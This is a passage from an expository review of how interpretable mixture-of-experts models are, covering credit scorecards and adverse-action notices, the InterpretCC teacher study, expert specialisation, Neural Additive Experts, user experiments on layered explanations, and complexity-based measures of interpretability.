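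One scorecard and several scorecards can both belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly equal accuracy. They can also be equally readable line by line, so a lender can choose the shorter model. The groups are also less meaningful than they look. On the credit bureau's data, the three methods used different characteristics to split customers into different groups, with almost no difference in accuracy, so a borrower's group depends largely on which method the analyst used.

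### What a refused applicant must be told

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons for the refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the lender followed its internal standards.

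Under the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A refused applicant therefore gets only the names of a few factors, far less than a local explanation in the sense used for the other models.

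With a single scorecard, choosing the factors is simple. Under the interpretation, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for all applicants, or for those who narrowly passed, and report the largest shortfalls.

When there are several scorecards, an applicant's group can determine which reasons rank highest. For example, two applicants might each have four inquiries and use 70% of their revolving credit, with one scored on the Federal Reserve's thin-file scorecard and the other on its clean-file scorecard. The averages below are calculated from the published points and the share of people in each range, using everyone on a scorecard as a proxy for its applicants.

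| Scorecard | Factor | Points | Average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file | Inquiries | −73 | −20 | 53 |
| Thin file | Use of revolving credit | −87 | −59 | 28 |
| Clean file | Inquiries | −16 | −12 | 4 |
| Clean file | Use of revolving credit | −63 | −15 | 48 |

Although both applicants have the same inquiries and the same use of credit, the first applicant's notice would rank the inquiries as the more important reason, and the second's would rank the use of credit higher. Each notice would be faithful to the scorecard behind it, but neither applicant could tell from it that the other group's scorecard would have reversed the order.

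It is less clear whether the group itself counts as a reason. "You were on the thin-file scorecard" would probably not be specific enough, because it describes the lender's system more than the applicant. But the lender did consider the fact behind it, that the applicant has only one or two accounts. If that fact lowered the score the most, the words "considered or scored" are a good argument for disclosing it.

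The usual methods would miss the number of accounts, however, because it is not one of the eight characteristics on the thin-file scorecard and so has no points and no shortfall. Serious blemishes can still appear among the reasons, because the major-derogatory scorecard also gives points for the number of public records and derogatory accounts. To find out whether the routing hurt a thin-file applicant, the lender would have to score the applicant again as if they had a third account.

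An applicant who wants to improve the score and whose notice lists inquiries will probably stop applying for credit and wait. But in the Federal Reserve's model, a third account would reduce the points lost for four inquiries from 73 to 16, even if opening it added a fifth inquiry. Opening the account would also change all the other points, so the total could rise or fall, and the notice would not help the applicant work out which.

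## Teachers and student performance: routing by topics that people name in advance

The Federal Reserve's scorecards show readers both the sorting questions and the points. InterpretCC, the system presented in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025), is designed to explain only the routing. It predicts, among other things, whether a student will pass an online course. People sort the student data into named topics in advance, such as effort or proactivity, and each topic has its own neural network. The explanation of a prediction lists the topics that the router switched on and how much weight each one had, but not how the networks processed the data.

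### Switching topics on and off

The version that uses topics, called Group Routing, computes

f(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢ(x) fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ contains only the features in group i, so each expert's input covers one topic. Gᵢ(x) is the router's weight on that group. The router is a neural network too, but it takes all the features as input. It scores every group and switches off those that score below a threshold. Several groups can stay on at once, so six groups allow 63 combinations.

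For the courses, the features are 45 weekly measures of how students click, watch videos and attempt quizzes, and the model receives only the first 40% of the weeks. Swamy and colleagues grouped these features in three ways. They grouped them by the research papers that proposed them, and by patterns of behaviour from learning science, such as consistency and control. For the third grouping, they prompted the language model GPT-4 to act as a learning scientist, and it returned six groups with names like "Video Engagement" and "Assessment Behavior".

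A second version, Feature Gating, needs no groups. Its router selects individual features and passes them to one neural network, so it has a selection step but only one expert. On the courses, it keeps about 10% of the 45 features for each student, or four to five.

### Accuracy on courses and tumours

Swamy and colleagues compared both versions with a plain neural network, the neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues, and a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which learns its own concepts during training and gives each one a score. The table shows percentages. Because fewer than 30% of students pass, the course results are reported as balanced accuracy, which gives the passing and failing groups equal weight.

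| Task | Plain network | Additive model | SENN concepts | Feature Gating | Group Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course DSP | 82.81 | 85.20 | 81.50 | 90.75 | 84.90 |
| Course Geo | 72.96 | 65.12 | 70.90 | 71.92 | 81.58 |
| Course HWTS | 73.93 | 73.11 | 75.10 | 82.89 | 78.34 |
| Course VA | 74.90 | 71.39 | 69.99 | 77.80 | 72.08 |
| Breast cancer | 89.70 | 88.77 | 85.26 | 78.19 | 94.85 |

The Group Routing figure for each course comes from whichever of the three groupings did best on that course. These figures average 79.2, compared with 76.2 for the plain network and 73.7 for the additive model. Using the same grouping for every course gives an average of 78.0 with GPT-4's groups, 77.1 with the behaviour patterns and 75.1 with the research papers. Sorting the features into named groups therefore reduces accuracy little or not at all here, but the advantage over the plain network is small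 and depends on the grouping.

The breast cancer result is weaker than it looks. The test set has about 57 patients, so the five-point lead over the plain network amounts to about three patients. The data are also easy to classify. Cowsik and Clark (2019), in *Breast Cancer Diagnosis by Higher-Order Probabilistic Perceptrons*, found that a naive Bayes classifier gets close to 95%. Naive Bayes is a kind of additive model because it adds up the evidence from each feature separately, so a single interpretable model can roughly match Group Routing on this task. According to UCI's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)*, the dataset's first users also looked for a small, readable classifier, made of one to three separating planes over at most four features.

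### What the teachers saw and rated

Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers through the research platform Prolific. The 2024 preprint of *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* reproduces the study materials and reports that they excluded five participants who did badly on the practice questions. About half of the teachers had taken or helped to create an online course. The researchers asked each teacher to imagine being a teaching assistant on a ten-week Master's course that only 23.1% of students pass. Predictions would be available after four weeks so that staff could help students at risk.

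The teachers saw four real students, three of whom had failed. For each student, they saw four models' predictions, each with a short text and a graph, in random order. They did not learn how accurate the models were or whether the student had passed.

- For Feature Gating, the text named the selected features, for example the time between quiz attempts and the total time spent on problems, and noted that the model had used only these. The graph showed the student's behaviour on each feature over the four weeks.
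- For Group Routing, the text named and defined the active topic, such as proactivity, and listed its features. The graph showed one line for the topic over the four weeks.
- For the additive model, the text explained that the model had used all 180 combinations of feature and week. A bar chart showed 15 of them: the five most positive, the five most negative and five with almost no effect.
- For SENN, the text gave the scores of five concepts known only by number. The graph showed the importance of all 180 combinations for each concept.

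The teachers rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria: whether it helped them understand the prediction (usefulness), let them judge whether to trust the model (trustworthiness), helped them give the student feedback (actionability), had enough detail to show why the model made the prediction (completeness), and included only necessary details (conciseness). The overall score weights the criteria by how important the teachers considered them.

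| Criterion | Additive model | SENN | Group Routing | Feature Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Overall | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Swamy and colleagues conclude that people prefer InterpretCC's explanations, but most of that preference is for Feature Gating, which has only one expert. Group Routing, the actual mixture, scored 3.41 overall, barely above SENN's 3.38. Teachers found Group Routing the most concise of the four but the least complete, and rated it below SENN for trustworthiness.

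The graphs may also explain part of the result. Both InterpretCC graphs showed what the student had done each week, while the other two showed importance scores. A teacher giving feedback needs to know what the student did, but a graph of behaviour could just as well accompany the top features of an additive model. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their presentation choices may have influenced the ratings. They refined the materials in four pilot rounds with eight learning scientists who did not know which method was the team's own.

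The study measured teachers' preferences, not their understanding. It did not ask them to predict what a model would do if the student behaved differently, whereas the 15-person study of store sales asked for this kind of prediction. Given Hase and Bansal's findings about ratings, the usefulness score of 3.53 does not show whether teachers understood the model.

### What a teacher can infer from the active topics

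In the example from the study materials, the model predicts that a student will fail, and proactivity is the only active topic. This topic has two features: how many videos from later weeks the student has already watched, and how long the student waits before watching new ones. The teacher can infer that the expert behind the prediction had access to only these two features. This gives the teacher less to examine, and it could help someone check that an expert has no access to a forbidden feature.

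The teacher can't tell which of the two measures mattered, or whether watching more videos early would have changed the prediction. The expert is a neural network, and it might respond only to a delay in the third week. The graph doesn't show what the expert responds to, because Swamy and colleagues computed its line for display by averaging the topic's normalised features. Two students with the same line could therefore get different predictions.

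A more serious problem arises with statements that Swamy and colleagues want their system to support, such as "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". That is true of the active experts, but the router takes all 45 features as input, so better quiz results might have switched on a different topic and changed the prediction.

In an extreme case, the routing could determine the entire prediction. Suppose the router identifies students who are likely to fail from their quiz results, then activates the proactivity expert for them and the effort expert for everyone else. The proactivity expert could then predict "fail" every time, whatever its input. The explanation would still be proactivity, although only the quiz results mattered. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the selection can encode the prediction in this way when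 a selector and a predictor train together, as they do in InterpretCC. The paper proposes checking for this with a separate predictor that can work from any subset of the features. If that predictor can't reach a similar answer from the selected features alone, the selection itself probably carries the information.

Swamy and colleagues used artificial data to test whether their explanations match the true pattern. They compared the five most important features in each explanation with the five that determined the answer. The overlap was 88% for Feature Gating, 76% for Group Routing and 76% for the additive model. This is some evidence that the selections reflect the data, at least on a simple problem, though the results varied a lot between runs.

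Swamy and colleagues agree that the router is a black box and say they designed it that way. They think users want to know which topics the model used and how important each one was, because users can act on that but not on the reason the topics were selected. This may be right for a teacher choosing what to discuss with a student, but it is wrong for a student who wants to know what would change the prediction, because the answer may depend on the routing. They note that InterpretCC could also use a readable router.

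### Names that don't fit their groups

Because no one interprets the networks themselves, the explanation depends heavily on the names of the groups, and some of the names are poor. The breast cancer data has 30 features, which are the mean, the standard error and the largest values of ten measurements over the nuclei in an image, according to the University of Wisconsin's original documentation, *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*. Swamy and colleagues grouped these features as if each group described one of three cell nuclei. They report that "Cell 3" had an average weight of 0.70 when active, compared with 0.25 and 0.40 for the other two.

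The mistake may come from a repackaged copy of the data, SCI2S's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) data set*, which mentions three different nuclei. If the groups follow the order of the columns, "Cell 3" contains the largest values. A doctor who read that the model relied on the third cell would look for a cell that doesn't exist, even though the routing was reported correctly.

Text data raise a similar problem. To classify news articles and film reviews, Swamy and colleagues assign each word to one of the ten main classes that libraries use to sort books, such as social sciences or language. The language group was active far more often than most other groups on the news data and had a high weight on the reviews. They suspect that on the reviews it collects words that don't fit any class well. If so, a reader who saw "language" in an explanation would learn very little.

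Some names are accurate but too broad. GPT-4's group "Interaction Patterns" has 22 features, almost half of the total, ranging from weekend clicks to the length of video pauses. Knowing that this group was active hardly narrows down what the student did. On the DSP course, the three groupings are within three points of each other in accuracy, yet the same student could get three different explanations depending on who named the topics.

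### Groups that training finds on its own

The alternative is to let training divide the work and then look for a pattern in the result. Krishnamurthy and Watkins tried this in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021). They call a division interpretable if different experts handle different classes, so that a person can trace an error to the router or to a particular expert. On an easy artificial problem with six clusters of points, two linear experts divided the clusters cleanly. On handwritten digits, the router used only three of five experts and sent most images to one of them. When they mixed digits with pictures of clothes, one expert handled both sandals and the digit 4.

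They then tested whether a readable division was less accurate. They trained five experts on two digits each and taught a router to choose among them. After that, they froze the router and trained five new experts from scratch under its division. They also froze a router from ordinary joint training and trained five new experts in the same way. The readable division had the lower error. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) report a later version of the experiment in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, with test errors of 8% for the readable division and 12% for the learned one on digits, and 10% and 15% respectively on digits mixed with clothes.

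These results are good evidence that joint training can miss a clearer and more accurate division, but weaker evidence that the whole model becomes readable. If an expert only has to tell a 0 from a 1, the router must already have narrowed ten digits down to two, and the router is a neural network that nobody can read. The researchers also built the division from the correct labels, whereas nobody has a list of the right groups for students at risk of failing.

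Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie reached a similar result in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, using artificial tasks with known rules. Models that assigned each rule to its own expert did best in 61% of the experiments, while ordinary jointly trained mixtures did best in only 7%. The correct assignment helped a lot when a task had many rules but not much when it had few.

Krishnamurthy and Watkins trace the poor divisions to the start of training. An expert that learns slightly faster gets more cases, so it keeps improving while the others get too few to learn from. In the worst case, called module collapse, the router sends everything to one expert, so the mixture is then a single model and a reader can ignore the router.

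Partial collapse is also common. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a mixture of 20 experts on a set of photographs with 100 classes, and the router used the experts about as unevenly as if it had divided the photographs equally between two of them and ignored the rest. With a penalty for uneven use, the equivalent number rose to about 16, but the error also rose, from 46.0% to 48.3%. Balanced use does not guarantee a clear division. In the 2021 experiments, a similar penalty brought all five digit experts into use, but the router still divided the 7s between two of them.

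Naming the groups in advance prevents one of these problems, because an expert that receives only video features can't start using quiz features, but the router can still rely mostly on one group. When the features were grouped by research paper, the router for the DSP course relied mostly on those from a single paper. If an explanation gives the same group for almost every student, it can't help a teacher tell them apart.

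### A router inside each feature

Neural Additive Experts make a different part of the model readable. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, start from an additive model and give each feature several curves instead of one. A router for that feature blends its curves, using the values of all the features to set the weights:

f(x) = c + Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) gᵢₖ(xᵢ)

Here gᵢₖ is the k-th curve for feature i, rᵢₖ(x) is its weight, and c is a constant. The prediction is still a sum with one contribution per feature, but the size of a contribution can now depend on the other features.

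One of their artificial datasets shows why this helps. The answer is x₁ − 0.5 plus or minus sin(4πx₁), apart from some noise, and a second feature determines the sign. At x₁ = 0.125, the answer is 0.625 or −1.375. An additive model can give x₁ only one curve, so the two waves cancel and leave almost a straight line. With several curves, the model recovers both waves, and the router uses the second feature to choose between them.

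The plot for each feature shows an upper and a lower limit on its contribution. The contribution always stays within these limits, whatever the other features are, because the weights are positive and add up to one. In the example, a reader who knows only that x₁ is 0.125 can tell that its contribution is between about −1.375 and 0.625, but needs the router to find the exact value.

Xiong and colleagues can narrow the range by penalising differences between a feature's curves. The table shows the effect on a house-price dataset. Additivity is the average share of the variation in a feature's contribution that comes from the feature itself, and it is 1 for an ordinary additive model.

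| Strength of the penalty | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The best ordinary additive model had an error of 0.558, and the best model with terms for pairs of features had 0.476. Neural Additive Experts did better than both at the recommended penalty of 0.1 and came close to the best black-box model, at 0.443. But at that penalty, about 44% of the variation in an average feature's contribution comes from the other features, and the plots show this part only as a range.

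Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature as the full explanation. Ten features need ten plots, while a model that also includes every pair of features would need 55. The explanation is shorter because it leaves out the router's coefficients. The router has a separate block of coefficients for the effect of each feature on each feature's weights, or 100 blocks for ten features.

In the house price data, longitude's contribution has a wide range between −120 and −119 degrees, with most houses near the lower limit. A plot of longitude and latitude shows that houses near the coast get a higher contribution than others at the same longitude. A buyer who saw only the longitude plot would know that location could matter a lot there, but not which way it affected a given house.

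The extra curves don't always improve accuracy. On Xiong and colleagues' income and credit datasets, the best ordinary additive models were exactly as accurate, and they have no router to explain.

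## Experiments on how people read layered explanations

The user studies of mixtures did not test the main question, because no participant had to work through a router and then an expert. The 15 people who predicted store sales saw only the chosen expert's weights, and the 56 teachers rated explanations without having to use them. More useful evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of explanation. In some, readers had to find the part that applied to a case before they could use it. In others, researchers made an explanation longer or more complicated in small steps and timed the readers.

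### Two-level rule sets

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, explain a neural network with rules on two levels. An outer rule describes a group of cases, and the inner rules below it give the predictions for that group, so the outer rules do the work of a router and the inner rules that of the experts. Their example explains a network that predicts depression from health records:

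| Group | Condition within the group | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | Past depression, but no insomnia or melancholy | Healthy |
| Men under 50 | Past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness | Depression |
| Women aged 50 or over | Depression in the family, melancholy and tiredness, but no insomnia | Depression |
| Women aged 50 or over | No depression in the family, insomnia, melancholy or tiredness | Healthy |
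| Default | Past depression and insomnia, but no tiredness and no exercise | Depression |
| Default | Weight gain, tiredness and melancholy, but no past depression | Depression |
| Default | Depression in the family, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness | Depression |

A patient who matches no rule gets whatever answer the network gives most often to such patients.

The method looks for short rules that agree with the network, cover nearly everyone and rarely overlap. It also penalises features that appear on both levels. In the example, age and sex appear only in the outer rules, and symptoms and medical history only in the inner ones, so a change in symptoms can't move a patient to another group. The electricity mixture lacks this advantage because its router and experts use the same readings.

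In the user study, 33 people each saw one of three explanations of the same network: two-level rules, a flat set of if-then rules in no particular order, or a rule list, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Everyone answered five questions, one of which asked whether a woman of 65 was certain to be healthy according to the explanation and, if not, what else had to be true. With the rules above, a reader can go straight to those for women aged 50 or over and answer that she must also have no family history of depression and no insomnia, melancholy or tiredness.

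Another 11 people answered the same questions using two-level rules whose groups matched each question. For example, for a question about a patient who smokes and doesn't exercise, the outer rules used smoking and exercise.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level rules | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Flat set of rules | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
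| Two-level rules matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, report identical figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The differences in accuracy are small. If 11 people saw each format, they gave 55 answers per format, and the formats in the first three rows got about 52, 49 and 46 correct answers. The differences in time are much larger, but with so few people, one or two slow readers could shift an average considerably.

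Layering may not be the only reason for the faster answers. To agree with the network on about 85% of patients, the two-level rules needed about ten conditions per rule, while the other formats needed at least 20, so people who saw the other formats may have had more to read. The question about the woman of 65 also matches one of the outer groups almost exactly, whereas readers would have had to go through every group to answer a question about insomnia in general.

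In the last row, matching the groups to the questions halved the time. A mixture's groups can't be rearranged for each question, because its router is part of the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues can regroup their rules because the rules only approximate the network. For the same reason, a reader can answer every question correctly according to the rules and still be wrong about the network.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also wanted to test LIME, a method that explains individual predictions with simple linear formulas. A set of these formulas can serve as an explanation of the whole model, but it does not specify where each formula applies. In early trials, people found it almost impossible to answer the questions with LIME, so the researchers dropped the test and asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use. All 12 chose the two-level rules. The preference is weak evidence, but the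 failed trial is directly relevant to mixtures of experts, because a set of LIME formulas is much like a set of experts without a router.

### Finding the rules that apply

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested more directly whether readers can find the relevant part of an explanation. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about a 31-node decision tree and a much shorter rule list, both of which explained a model that predicts diabetes risk.

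Some questions were about subgroups. One asked which patients a stop-smoking programme should target, so the students had to find the group in which smoking affected the prediction. Another required them to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients who take arthritis medication. 65% got this right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Across all five questions, the students did better with the tree, despite its length. In a second test, on balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with 15 nodes had no significant advantage over a flat set of rules.

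A tree sends each patient down one path, and a reader can ignore the rest of the tree. With a rule list, the reader has to check that no earlier rule applies before using a later one. Bastani and colleagues point out that comparing the first and sixth rules of their list means thinking about the four rules between them. A router that compares 20 scores has a similar drawback, because whether it picks one expert depends on the scores of the other 19. A router made of a few yes-or-no questions, like the one in the Federal Reserve's credit model, is closer to a tree.

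The diabetes tree also shows what readers can gain from groups. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicts a lower risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The pattern holds only inside this group. For example, abdominal pain has a correlation of about +0.01 with high risk among all patients but −0.10 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. A standard ranking of features for the whole model placed none of the diagnoses in this part of the tree in the top 40, so a reader of that ranking would have missed the pattern.

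### The cost of a newly defined concept

Two larger sets of experiments measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) invented rules about aliens' food preferences and medical treatment so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw some facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

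The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten, the number of terms in each recommendation, how often the same conditions appeared, and the number of newly defined concepts. In one set of rules, for instance, an alien counts as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and a later line recommends fruit and grains on windy weekends. In other versions, the researchers wrote out the definition wherever it was needed instead of giving it a name.

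Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiments and added two tasks, in which participants worked out a recommendation themselves (simulation) and decided whether changing a fact would affect whether a recommendation was right (a "what if" question). Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and analysed 452, and Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and analysed 367. Nearly everyone excluded had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

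The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer, according to the researchers' regressions.

| Change | Food, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Food, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Each condition appears once more | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
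| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

An extra concept added more time than an extra line in all four columns. Repeating conditions added little time, and its effect in the 2019 experiments could have been due to chance. These changes had little effect on accuracy. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so participants probably handled most of the added difficulty by taking longer.

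The last row surprised both teams, who had expected names to help. Some of the extra time comes from the added line that defines each name. The rules had three concepts on average, and at the measured time per line, three added lines would account for 10 to 11 of the 12 to 15 extra seconds in the 2018 experiments, but only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 in the 2019 experiments. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may also make the rules harder to scan.

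An expert's label in a mixture is much like one of these names. If a router's explanation ends with "expert 7", the reader has to remember the label and find the matching formula elsewhere. The results suggest putting the condition and the formula together, as in "for incomes below 50, the score is 20 + 0.4 × income". Two-level rules do this by placing each group's description directly above its rules. This may be why layering was associated with faster answers for the depression rules, while named concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments.

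The comparison with mixtures is imperfect, because readers of the alien rules needed every concept to find the answer. With hard routing, a reader needs only one expert's formula, so adding an expert may add less work for the reader than adding a concept. But with a linear router, the reader has another score to compare for each added expert.

The concepts in these experiments were also deliberately arbitrary. Coughing, for example, has no obvious connection to wind. Both teams cite an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. Readers have to study "expert 7" before the label means anything to them, unlike a group such as "women aged 50 or over". Layering is therefore more likely to help when the groups match categories that readers already use. The topics that people chose for student data can meet this condition, but a label like "Cell 3"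 for the largest measurements in a tumour image makes the explanation worse.

Working memory may explain this. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and that an item can be a familiar group of smaller parts. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most people but three to someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues also cited working memory when they recommended small trees and two to five experts.

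The seven-item limit applies to what readers have to remember from one step to the next, not to the size of the model. In the alien experiments, the rules stayed on the screen, and accuracy hardly changed even with ten lines. In a mixture, readers might have to remember one label, or 20 router scores if they don't write them down.

People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer "what if" questions than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and made more mistakes. In the experiments that varied length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high as for simulation. The changed fact always moved the alien to a different line of the rules, much as a change in income can move a borrower to another expert. Lage and colleagues didn't test changes that kept the alien on the same line, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty came from the move itself.

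### Counting the steps in a mixture

The alien rules involved no arithmetic, but many mixtures have linear formulas in both the router and the experts. Slack and colleagues tested how well people carry out such calculations. Participants could use a calculator and got a form with a box for each product and sum. Even so, only 46% got both the simulation and the "what if" question right for a single linear formula with two to five inputs, compared with 64% for decision trees and 36% for small neural networks.

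Their idea of counting a model's operations also works for the small electricity mixture, which has two experts, three past readings and two past errors. As printed, each router score takes five multiplications and four additions. The reader computes both scores, compares them and applies one expert, which takes three multiplications and two additions. The total is 9 + 9 + 1 + 5 = 24 operations. Merging the two scores into one condition reduces this to 9 + 1 + 5 = 15. A single linear formula with the same three readings takes 5 operations.

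These counts assume the reader already has the past errors. To calculate an expert's error, the reader has to apply its formula to earlier readings, subtract the result from the actual demand and square the difference, which takes seven operations, or 14 for both experts. Ismail and colleagues define the error as an average of such squares, so the full calculation can take longer.

| Task | Mixture as printed | Mixture with merged scores | One linear formula |
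|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, past errors given | 24 | 15 | 5 |
| Forecast, one past error recovered for each expert | 38 | 29 | 5 |
| New forecast after a change in the latest reading, same expert | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| New forecast after a change in the latest reading, other expert | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The last two rows assume that the reader still has the earlier results and that the past errors stay the same. With the single formula, the reader multiplies the change by one coefficient and adds the result to the old forecast. With the mixture, the reader also has to update and check the router's condition, and if it switches to the other expert, the reader has to work out a new formula from the start.

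A forecast from the mixture takes at least three times as many operations as one from the single formula, and nearly six times as many if the reader checks the past errors. Readers will probably take longer with the mixture, since people took longer on each of the tasks set by Slack and colleagues when there were more operations, but they won't necessarily make more mistakes.

Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that have more than 100 operations. Some of their participants spent over half an hour on a neural network, the only kind of model in the study with counts that high. The threshold doesn't apply to the table, because their software also counted various true-or-false checks and each value it read from memory.

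Most of the extra work comes from the linear router. The lender's mixture, which switches experts at an income of 50 thousand, takes three operations (one comparison, one multiplication and one addition), while a single linear formula in income takes two. With small trees as experts and a map as the router, a mixture can take fewer operations per prediction than a single model, as it may for the steel plates.

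### Seeing more of a model and missing its mistakes

A two-part explanation also puts more numbers in front of the reader at once. The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* tested this effect on 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions matched for nearly every apartment.

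In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

The two-feature model has three numbers, including the intercept, and the eight-feature model has nine. The electricity example grows similarly, from three numbers for a single linear formula to 11 for the complete mixture, so a full explanation of even this small mixture could overwhelm some readers. Showing only the chosen expert would keep the display short but leave out the routing decision.

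The researchers also tested whether people noticed a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how unusual it is for an apartment to have more bathrooms than bedrooms, so they predicted much too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the coefficients showed the source of the error.

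Two later experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the other, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared for people who saw a note pointing out unusual apartments.

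A router might sometimes provide a similar warning. If it sent apartments with odd layouts to a separate expert and the explanation described that group in plain words, readers would have a reason to look more closely. A label such as "expert 7" would not give them that reason, and showing the router's coefficients could add to the overload. Both effects are guesses, because the apartment experiments did not include a router.

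None of these studies compared a mixture with a single model of the same accuracy. The apartment experiments offer a good design for such a test because only the presentation differed between groups of participants. Researchers could take two linear formulas for two groups of borrowers and rewrite them as one formula with correction terms for the second group. Both versions would give every borrower the same score, so any difference in readers' speed or accuracy would come from the presentation. Some questions would have to involve changes that move a borrower to the other group, because a question that stays within one group requires only one of the two formulas.

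## Theorems on the cost of explaining one model and several

Mathematicians can prove how much work a computer needs to answer exact questions about a mixture and about an equally accurate single model, though nobody has timed readers on the two. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing kinds of model this way. They define one kind as more interpretable than another if answering a given question about it belongs to an easier class of problems. This notion, computational interpretability, does not take human readers into account, but it allows proofs about one model and several.

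### Two exact questions

Suppose a lender approves any application with at least 4 points. A steady job earns 3 points, a clean payment record 2, owning a home 2 and having savings 1. An applicant with a steady job and a clean record, but no home or savings, scores 5 and gets the loan.

The settling question is whether a given set of features guarantees the outcome, whatever the other features are. The job and the clean record together guarantee it, because they already add up to 5 points. The job alone doesn't, because an applicant with nothing else scores 3. The smallest-change question is how few features have to change to reverse the outcome. Here the answer is one, because without the job the applicant has only 2 points.

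A computer can answer both questions quickly for any formula of this kind. To check whether some features settle the outcome, it sets all the others to their least favourable values and adds up the points once. To find the smallest change, it changes the feature that loses the applicant the most points, then the next, until the outcome flips.

Explanations of decision trees are also easy to compute. To test whether some features settle the outcome, the computer follows every branch that those features allow and checks whether they all lead to the same answer. To find the smallest change that would reverse the outcome, it counts the features that would have to change to reach each endpoint with the opposite answer, then picks the lowest count. A tree with 20 endpoints needs at most 20 counts.

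Trying every combination of features would work for any model with yes/no features, but 30 features already have over a billion combinations.

### Easy and hard problems

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² for n features. Doubling n multiplies n² steps by four, whereas adding a single feature is enough to double 2ⁿ steps.

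Some problems have solutions that are quick to check but apparently slow to find. An example is the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 12 and the target 16, checking the solution 3 + 5 + 8 takes two additions. But a list of 60 numbers has over 10¹⁸ subsets, and no known method is fast for every such list if the numbers are long enough.

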